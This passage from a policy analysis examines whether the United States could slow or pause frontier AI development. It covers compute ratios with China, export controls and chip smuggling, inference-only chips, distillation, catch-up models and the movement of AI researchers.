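The production ratio is the highest because China buys, rents or smuggles much of the compute it uses. American production here must mean American-designed chips, since TSMC does most of the manufacturing.

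The 16-to-1 ratio is the hardest to interpret. 80,000 Hours quotes it alongside an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese developers close about half the gap by training on American models' answers. By that estimate, the training helps them as much as having four times as many chips. Four is halfway to 16 on a logarithmic scale, so both numbers probably come from one calculation about leading labs. If so, the ratio depends on which labs are compared. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over 10 times as much on compute as the Chinese startups MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. The ratio would be much lower for a Chinese giant such as Alibaba.

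Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 is lower than the 14 to 1 ratio for ownership, probably in part because Chinese companies use many chips they don't officially own. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad make up a fifth of China's compute. Counting them would lower the ownership ratio to about 11 to 1, and counting smuggled chips would lower it further.

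The ratio between individual labs is even smaller because American compute is divided among more large companies. China could narrow this gap without new chips by pooling the compute it has. In the scenario behind AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the Chinese government gathers much of the country's compute into one national project. The ratio between labs therefore matters most in a race to build the best model. The ratio between countries, which is large by every estimate, better indicates whether China could take over work displaced by an American pause.

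### Why training is easier to restrict than inference

Training a model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few, according to Barnett. The difference comes from how training works. Chips can share the calculations within one training step, but they must all exchange results with each other before the next step begins, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Tens of thousands of chips must therefore work as one machine, with very fast connections between them. Running a finished model doesn't require this, because each copy can answer its own users separately. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive.

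The Berkeley statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, at a site larger than Central Park. That would be at least 290 million chip-hours. A cluster of 760 chips, about the size at which a new American rule on rented compute applies, would take more than 40 years to do the same training run, even if its chips were as fast as OpenAI's.

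Large-scale inference is visible too. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, so a government could restrict a popular chatbot through the same data centers. It could hardly prevent someone from running a single copy of a model on a few chips, which matters most for models that can do AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that inspectors could be highly confident that nobody was using models this way only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

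Limits on AI training are harder to enforce because the same chips can both train models and run them (inference). *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* found no working demonstration of a method that could ensure that chips meant only for inference were not also training a model.

### How governments could lose control

Barnett's plan for restraining AI would ban training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centers, and limit research that undermines the threshold. It builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues that its proposal would be technically sufficient today but less so as AI advances. Barnett looks at what could make such a plan fail.

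Chips that governments can't locate pose the most immediate threat. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, states may stockpile chips before a ban, and governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. Even if governments tracked 95% of today's chips, the remaining 5% would amount to about a million H100-equivalents, enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's, by Epoch AI's estimate. New chips are much easier to track because few factories make them.

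Distributed training would let developers connect many small clusters, each below the legal limit. AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish better ways to do this. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. But a skilled evader might disguise the transfers, and a lower monitoring threshold would mean inspecting many more sites.

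Better algorithms weaken the plan even if every large cluster is monitored. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the run that would take 760 chips more than 40 years today would, two years from now, take them about five months. Barnett warns that one consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which a government can no longer enforce the policy.

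Once a dangerous model exists, deleting it may not restore control. Developers save many copies during training, and nobody has found a way to prove to another state that all of them have been deleted. If the weights become public, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse, anyone with a suitable small cluster can run the model.

Automated research would make several of these problems worse. Few people can advance frontier AI today, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret program unnoticed. Running a model that could do their work would require only inference, the hardest use of compute to monitor.

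Barnett gives no date for any of this and admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. The paper's case for acting early rests on that uncertainty, so it will persuade only people who already think a pause might be needed. Still, algorithms are improving quickly and AI already does some of the research, so restricting computing power probably won't control AI development indefinitely. Barnett recommends building location tracking into new chips and steering small buyers toward cloud services instead of selling them chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks that governments and companies could introduce sooner, in about a year, to establish where exported chips are, who uses them and for what.

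### What export controls have done to China

American export controls are the best evidence on what happens when a country can't get all the compute it wants. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry.

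Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that fall just under the legal limits. Renting is a bigger source of computing power. The controls restricted chip sales to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from using the same chips in foreign data centers. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

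Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In April 2026, Epoch AI cited an estimate of more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and doubted that smuggling could supply the millions needed to close the gap. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the chips Epoch AI counted as Chinese-owned a year earlier.

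Some of the evidence is public. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China, because many servers arrive through other countries. Ordinary servers account for some of this gap, but servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

On November 19, 2026, the United States extended its controls to rented compute. A data center anywhere outside the United States now needs an American license to receive advanced chips if it gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. A foreign data center with chips already installed needs a new authorization if it later starts serving such customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments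 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licenses as well.

The rule has gaps. Chinese companies may still rent chips inside the United States, and computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt. ChinaTalk warns that a broad reading of this exemption could let through a great deal of computing. In its model, each 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the country's frontier compute by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute.

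Chinese companies already report effects from U.S. restrictions. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of computing power "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said it might scale back its data center plans, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Executives have a reason to blame Washington for their own delays, but their companies would have little reason to rent chips in Malaysia or risk buying smuggled ones if Chinese chips worked as well. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese labs used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the labs could only have rented or smuggled, according to ChinaTalk.

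The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, measured by rated speed, and that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If DeepSeek succeeds, the case for relying on American chips as a means of control will weaken. But China is at least 10 years behind the United States in making the best chips, according to the same article, and industry insiders told its reporters that the domestic clusters built with smuggled chips fall far short of what training needs.

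Leaky controls have therefore probably slowed China, though nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without them. A domestic pause should be easier to enforce because a government could use its own courts, tax records and inspectors to find violators, whereas China's government wants its companies to have more chips.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which cannot perform some of the operations that training needs. Companies would gradually retire the older chips, and until then inspectors would check that nobody used them for prohibited training. The researchers think the pause could last 10 years or more, depending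 on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Three of the authors, Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, argue in Mint that countries could keep the economic benefits of existing AI this way. They also think large-scale cheating would be hard to hide. A cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's best models, and would have to persuade the world that those chips were doing profitable inference.

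Taalas, a Toronto startup, already makes one kind of inference-only chip, the HC1, which has a small Meta model fixed permanently in its circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports Taalas's claim that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. But the model has only 8 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 such chips at the same density. A chip with a fixed model also loses much of its value when a better model comes out. A pause would reduce this problem because the model would stay current for longer.

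The older chips are the plan's weakest point. Replacing them would take years, and Fithian acknowledges the tools for checking their use are still in development. In the Nautilus interview, he says China has less hardware than OpenAI. The claim matches Epoch AI's figures for chips owned at the end of 2025, but looks doubtful if rented and smuggled chips are included. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that China had access to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in large clusters by November 2026.

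Inference-only chips would also allow some kinds of AI progress. Barnett notes that reasoning models can become more capable by running for longer, without further training. Existing models could also continue to do AI research. According to the proposal, the chips could run only approved models, which would help if regulators withheld approval from models capable of AI research. The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so chips like it would be easier to produce in large numbers but harder to control through those two bottlenecks.

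### What one government can do alone, and what takes allies

The United States can stop most frontier training without other countries' consent, because the leading developers and their main suppliers of compute are American. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies use all of their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training. Cloud companies' records would help regulators check compliance.

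The US government also claims authority already over many chips abroad, including certain foreign-made ones that rely on American technology, and the November rule applies to them in foreign data centers. The export ban in Sanders's data center bill could use the same powers. It would probably keep large numbers of advanced American chips out of countries without comparable laws for some years, although recent smuggling suggests that some would still get in.

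No other government has this much power over both developers and chips. China can stop its own developers, but most countries could halt only the small amount of frontier training within their borders. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have little frontier AI development to stop, but each could disrupt the supply of new chips to everyone else.

The United States would need these governments to cooperate, or would have to pressure their companies, to get the world's factories to make inference-only chips or chips with other built-in controls. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe chips with a built-in limit on calculations and licenses that a chip would need to run. They acknowledge that many such hardware changes are not yet ready for use.

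Controls on new chips also take effect slowly, because they don't cover the millions already installed. For a six-month pause, the United States could rely mainly on orders to domestic companies. A 10-year pause would require cooperation from the chipmaking countries, and also from China unless its own chip industry remained far behind.

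## If the leading country slows down, how fast do others catch up?

A rival that learns from the leader also slows down when the leader does, so it usually takes longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. The extra time depends on how much of its progress the rival makes on its own, and researchers disagree about that.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 separates two meanings of "the gap". The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. This is the lead, and anyone can estimate it from the scores and release dates of existing models. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If the leader stops, this is the catch-up time, which can only be forecast. Amodei treats the two gaps as equal when he makes the American lead the limit on any slowdown.

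### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Other estimates from 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at six and a half months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that put the Chinese model GLM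 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

The lead looks much smaller in test scores than in months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). But converting that percentage into months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising.

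Release dates probably understate the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, chief AI scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate the American lead, has also said the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models.

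A better estimate of how fast others catch up would not settle the policy question. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown safe and getting no clear answer.

### What followers learn from the leader

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it is appealing because training requires large amounts of high-quality data, which an existing model can generate automatically. Much distillation is legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it, as the think tank CNAS (2026) notes.

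The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models on a large scale without permission. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that three of them had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 accounts. By September, it had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

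Distillation saves compute because a follower can skip much of the trial and error. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A follower can train on the successful answers instead. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples written by the company's most powerful model.

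A single test can exaggerate the benefit of distillation, however. When Epoch AI looked at Alibaba's Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, the saving in compute was several-fold on a science test but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for several times less compute across a broad range of abilities, but probably not for ten times less. Distilled models also tend to know fewer facts, and their developers still need to run their own reinforcement learning.

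Distillation is only one kind of spillover. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Followers also read published research, hire people, buy training data after its price has fallen, and sometimes steal secrets. Just knowing that a method works helps them decide where to use their compute. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Several labs followed with their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

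A follower that understands a new method may still need another three months to train a model with it. Knowledge also flows in both directions, since American companies read Chinese research and can use Chinese open-weight models.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, says Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

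ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives another reason, citing a Chinese outlet's account of a staff meeting where the founder, Zhang Yiming, said that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. According to the same article, Chinese labs lead the world in making models more efficient, but mostly use those innovations to imitate American products, releasing their versions four to six months after the originals. If that is right, an American halt would deprive them of products to imitate as well as training data.

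### How many months is a compute advantage worth?

The Institute for Progress estimates the effect of distillation by starting from compute. According to ChinaTalk, the institute estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Past gains from compute suggest that this advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments, the institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lead Epoch AI measures.

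Suppose that the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, R. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months:

lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂ R months

If the United States halved the compute it uses to develop AI, R would fall from 16 to 8 and the lead from compute would shrink by 3.25 months. The effect on the actual lead depends on distillation, which might still recover 6.5 months or might still recover half of the lead from compute, which would now be smaller.

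| American compute in use | Ratio to China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 0 |

Recovering half seems more realistic, because a follower closer to the leader has less to learn from it. On that assumption, halving American compute would shorten the actual lead by about 1.6 months.

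The institute's estimate that distillation is equivalent to having four times as much compute fits the logarithmic rule, since that is two doublings, or 6.5 months. Two points can't prove that the curve is logarithmic. The size of the effect is also plausible, because a lead of 3.25 months per doubling implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. That is close to the 15-fold growth that would result if physical compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, as in the lower estimates discussed earlier.

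If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and doubles every 2.1 months. A 16-fold advantage would then give a lead of 8.5 months, and halving American compute would shorten it by only 2.1 months.

Other forecasters differ on how long a lead a compute advantage gives. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, whereas the rule gives about 11 months. AI Futures Project expects a fivefold advantage to give three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies. The rule gives 7.5 months before accounting for distillation.

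The choice of compute ratio matters more than these differences. If a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, compute alone would give it a lead of 5.9 months. Distillation worth 6.5 months would then have erased that lead, but measurements still show one. Either 3.5 is too low for this purpose, or distillation matters less than the institute thinks.

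The calculation also assumes that American compute keeps growing from its lower level. Under a fixed ceiling, the American lead would shrink by another 3.25 months each time Chinese compute doubled.

### Why catching a halted leader may take a year

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published a model of what happens when one country stops and the other does not. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides the follower's monthly progress into two parts:

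follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that spillover closes each month. The follower catches up quickly while the gap is wide because it has a lot to learn from the leader. As it approaches a leader that has stopped, it runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own research.

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower starts six months behind, at -0.0585. Spillover closes 10.6% of the gap each month, so it initially adds 0.0062 a month to the follower's capability, while the follower's own research adds 0.0014. Spillover therefore supplies about 81% of the follower's initial progress.

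The follower's research speeds up while the leader is paused, because the follower's compute doubles every six months and better models help with the research. Solving the equation with Gan's parameters gives the following progress over time.

| Months since the leader stopped | Share of the original gap left | Follower's speed, compared with the start | Share of progress from spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
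| 0 | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| 3 | 66% | 77% | 70% |
| 6 | 39% | 60% | 53% |
| 9 | 18% | 49% | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 42% | 0 |

A follower that kept its original speed would draw level in less than eight months. In the model it takes 12, twice the lead.

Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by AI Futures Project, then chose the values of δ and the follower's own research to fit them. The 81% follows from those assumptions and does not measure China's dependence on the United States. It is also sensitive to them: in a simpler version with constant research speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a spillover share of 94% if the lead is four months, but only 58% if it is eight. The model shows how a follower could need longer than the lead to catch up, but it does not establish whether China would.

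The Institute for Progress figures offer a rough check that does not depend on Gan's assumptions. If compute alone would put Chinese labs 13 months behind, they would need about 13 months to reach today's American level by themselves. They could also keep learning from American models already on the market, so catching up would probably take between 6.5 and 13 months. By this estimate, the United States could stop for six months and still be ahead, though perhaps only slightly, but stopping for a year would risk losing the lead.

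Slowing down is much safer for the lead than stopping. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. The leader has so much compute that it could keep up that pace with about 0.86% of it, compared with 50% at full speed. But at 0.86%, it would have almost no lead left and no time to respond to a surprise. If it used only 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

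### Capping research compute or delaying release

One way the United States might slow down alone is to restrict what companies put into research, by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because rivals would have fewer new American advances to copy and each further step in capability takes several times more compute, which China lacks. mtslive, in *America First*, also thinks that slowing American models would probably slow open models in the rest of the world.

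The other way is to let companies keep developing models but make them wait longer before release. Suppose drafting gives Chinese labs six months of progress, and American companies hold each new model for an extra six months. The Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. The argument is weaker for other kinds of spillover, since a delay doesn't stop researchers from changing jobs or spies from stealing model weights.

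A release delay would also make the lead look smaller than it is. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, so an extra six-month delay could remove most of the measured lead while American labs stayed just as far ahead in private. Politicians might then conclude that the policy had failed.

A cap on research compute slows the growth of AI capabilities, including those that companies use internally. A release delay gives testers more time before the public gets new models, but the companies' internal systems improve as fast as before. A government worried mainly about AI that speeds up its own development would therefore gain little from a release delay. ChinaTalk suggests combining the two measures.

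Some slowdowns might increase the danger. Gan compares several rules by the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, or escapes human control, before one country reaches the top of the scale. The absolute probabilities are assumptions, so only the comparisons are informative. A monthly risk ceiling makes the leader slow down whenever its estimated risk gets too high. This lowers the probability of a catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97% when a racing follower is included. A rule that makes researchers use models from some months earlier lowers the leader's own figure to 68% but raises the global one to 87%. Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next.

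This is because both rules delay the leader most near the end, when models are most capable and most dangerous, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up. Gan finds that a fixed division of compute works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. When 5% of compute goes to capability research, 25% to safety and the rest to customers, the global probability falls to 41%.

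This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes. If the follower's program also finishes, the global probability is 99% in a full race, 99% with the risk ceiling and 97% with the delayed research models. The two rules then help little, but they no longer make matters worse.

### Could the United States make up lost ground?

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lasting advantage, which is compute rather than a lead of a few months. Even if Chinese models caught up, an American lab could still do research faster because it could run more experiments at once and use more copies of its models as researchers.

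Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute would make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

By the same rule, the American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own compute. If it used 57%, it would do research 1.4 times as fast and have 43% left for safety, security and customers. If it lost its lead, though, it would not regain it quickly. If the two labs were level, the American lab would need about 21 months to build a six-month lead working 1.4 times as fast, or about 13 months working 1.9 times as fast. Spillover would lengthen both times.

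Parrack also argues that pacing might cause no overall delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. That is plausible for a modest slowdown, but it doesn't show that a long pause would save as much time as it took. A slower pace would also give American labs time to protect their models from theft. Parrack considers this essential because a rival that stole the best model's weights could catch up immediately.

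### What could speed up the follower

The cases below, from Gan's model, all start with a six-month American lead and show how much the catch-up time changes under different assumptions about the follower.

| Assumption about the follower | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|
| Spillover closes the gap half as fast | 14.9 months |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| Gan's main case, with 81% of progress from spillover | 12 months |
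| 41% of progress from spillover, the rest from own research | 7.6 months |
| Keeps pace entirely through its own research | 6 months |
| Has as much compute as the leader and no spillover | 4.4 months |

If Chinese labs make most of their own progress, the catch-up time moves toward six months and the leader gets little extra time. They have the talent to do so. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, Hindustan Times reports, although many work outside China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead a widely watched coding leaderboard, though only briefly. But Epoch AI notes that companies with plenty of compute, mainly OpenAI and Google, developed many of the most important methods. Chinese labs therefore probably depend on American progress to some extent, even if the 81% estimate is too high.

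**Pooled compute** is a more serious objection to Parrack's argument. On the figures given earlier, a single Chinese project that pooled the country's compute could have up to about twice as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. OpenAI has surely grown since then, but the project might still come close to the largest American lab. The last row of the table would then be a better guide than the main case. Pooling would be costly for China, because its companies would have to give up chips that now serve customers. The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, though it would have to force or persuade several rival companies to cooperate.

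If export controls fail and China's compute doubles through smuggling, foreign rental or domestic production, the logarithmic rule implies that the US lead would shrink as much as if the United States had halved its own compute. A government that slowed its companies while letting more chips reach China would therefore shrink its lead in both ways. Recent evidence suggests that the controls are still constraining Chinese labs. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware attributes some of the pressure on Chinese labs to tighter American rules on rented compute. DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips may weaken that pressure later.

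American companies are already making their models harder to copy through distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data, and that its measures might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures for recent measures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) doubts that technical measures alone will be enough, because they don't remove the incentive to distill. Companies also can't hide everything worth copying, because customers need to see the code that a model writes for them.

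If the measures against distillation last, they should lengthen the American lead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. But Chinese labs would then no longer be learning from American models, so an American slowdown would no longer slow them. The United States might therefore gain only a little more time to pause. On the Institute for Progress figures, ending distillation would raise the lead from 6.5 to 13 months, but the time Chinese labs would need to catch up during a pause would not rise much above 13 months, and it may already be close to 12.

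## Would researchers and companies move abroad?

A pause of a few months would probably move few researchers abroad, because people change countries slowly and few other places have the chips for frontier training. In a pause of several years, the leading country could lose many more, including people who would otherwise have moved there. These losses would help rivals catch up, because they learn from the people they hire as well as from the leading country's models.

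### Where leading researchers study and work

The most consistent count of top AI researchers is based on who publishes at NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference and continues two smaller counts. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. The table adds figures from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* and, for 2019, from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025).

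| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 675 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The conference grew from 9,617 authors in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. If the samples are representative, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, to about 8,700, while the number in China quadrupled. The falling American share therefore does not mean that researchers are leaving.

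Of these researchers in China, 97% took their first degree there. Of those in the United States, only 34% took theirs in America, slightly fewer than the 35.7% who, according to Qian, took theirs in China. An American pause would therefore affect many people who already know another country well enough to work there.

Hindustan Times points out that the sample has too many academics and too few people from industry. It is better evidence of where machine-learning research happens than of where OpenAI or Anthropic staff might go.

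### The 87 researchers who stayed

Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian and others who doubt that America is losing its talent cite this figure, which comes from Sheehan and Zhuang. They went back to the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, found the 100 who had taken their first degree in China and worked or studied in the United States, and looked up where each one was six years later. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries. Of the 87 who remained, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts.

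Chinese researchers stayed in the US even though, from 2018, they faced long visa delays, talk of a ban on Chinese students, and a series of espionage cases, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

The sample is small, so random error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 79% to 92%. It also records where people were at only two dates, so it misses anyone who left and came back. If the figure is accurate, about 2.3% of the group left each year. But the United States was then the best place in the world to do frontier research, and it would not be during a pause.

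A headcount also understates the loss if the people who leave are unusually able. One of the ten returnees was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Another returnee also founded a startup, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

### Fewer people are arriving

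The flow of new people into the United States has weakened much more than the existing workforce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that, in data on AI authors and inventors outside China, the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. Net inflow (arrivals minus departures) fell 92% between its 2022 peak and 2025 but stayed positive.

The Carnegie Endowment's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 seems to contradict this, but that gain accumulated over many years of migration. It is the difference between the roughly 3,500 people in the sample who work in the United States and the 1,369 who earned their first degrees there. It can stay large long after new arrivals have slowed.

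Part of the decline is worldwide. BCG's *Global Mobility of Highly Skilled Talent Falls Nearly 12%* (2026) found that 12% fewer AI professionals moved between countries in 2025 than in 2024. BCG counts a much broader group than Stanford does, but a 12% fall can hardly explain most of an 80% fall. BCG also found that the United States' share of AI professionals who moved fell, while its share of other skilled workers who moved rose.

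American visa policy has become harsher and less predictable. The Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on people living abroad who applied for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. A judge blocked the fee in June 2026. In August the administration proposed a $103,000 fee, which the Department of Homeland Security expected to paralyze 76% of small businesses, according to *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In September the administration renewed the blocked $100,000 fee, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026).

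Applications for the yearly H-1B allocation fell from 343,981 to 211,600, but the leading AI labs filed more. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H 1B* reports that between the second quarters of fiscal 2025 and 2026, certified applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI. A recruiter called the H-1B fee "a rounding error" compared with the loss from missing the right researcher. The fee probably does more harm to startups and new graduates, some of whom the labs would have wanted to hire later.

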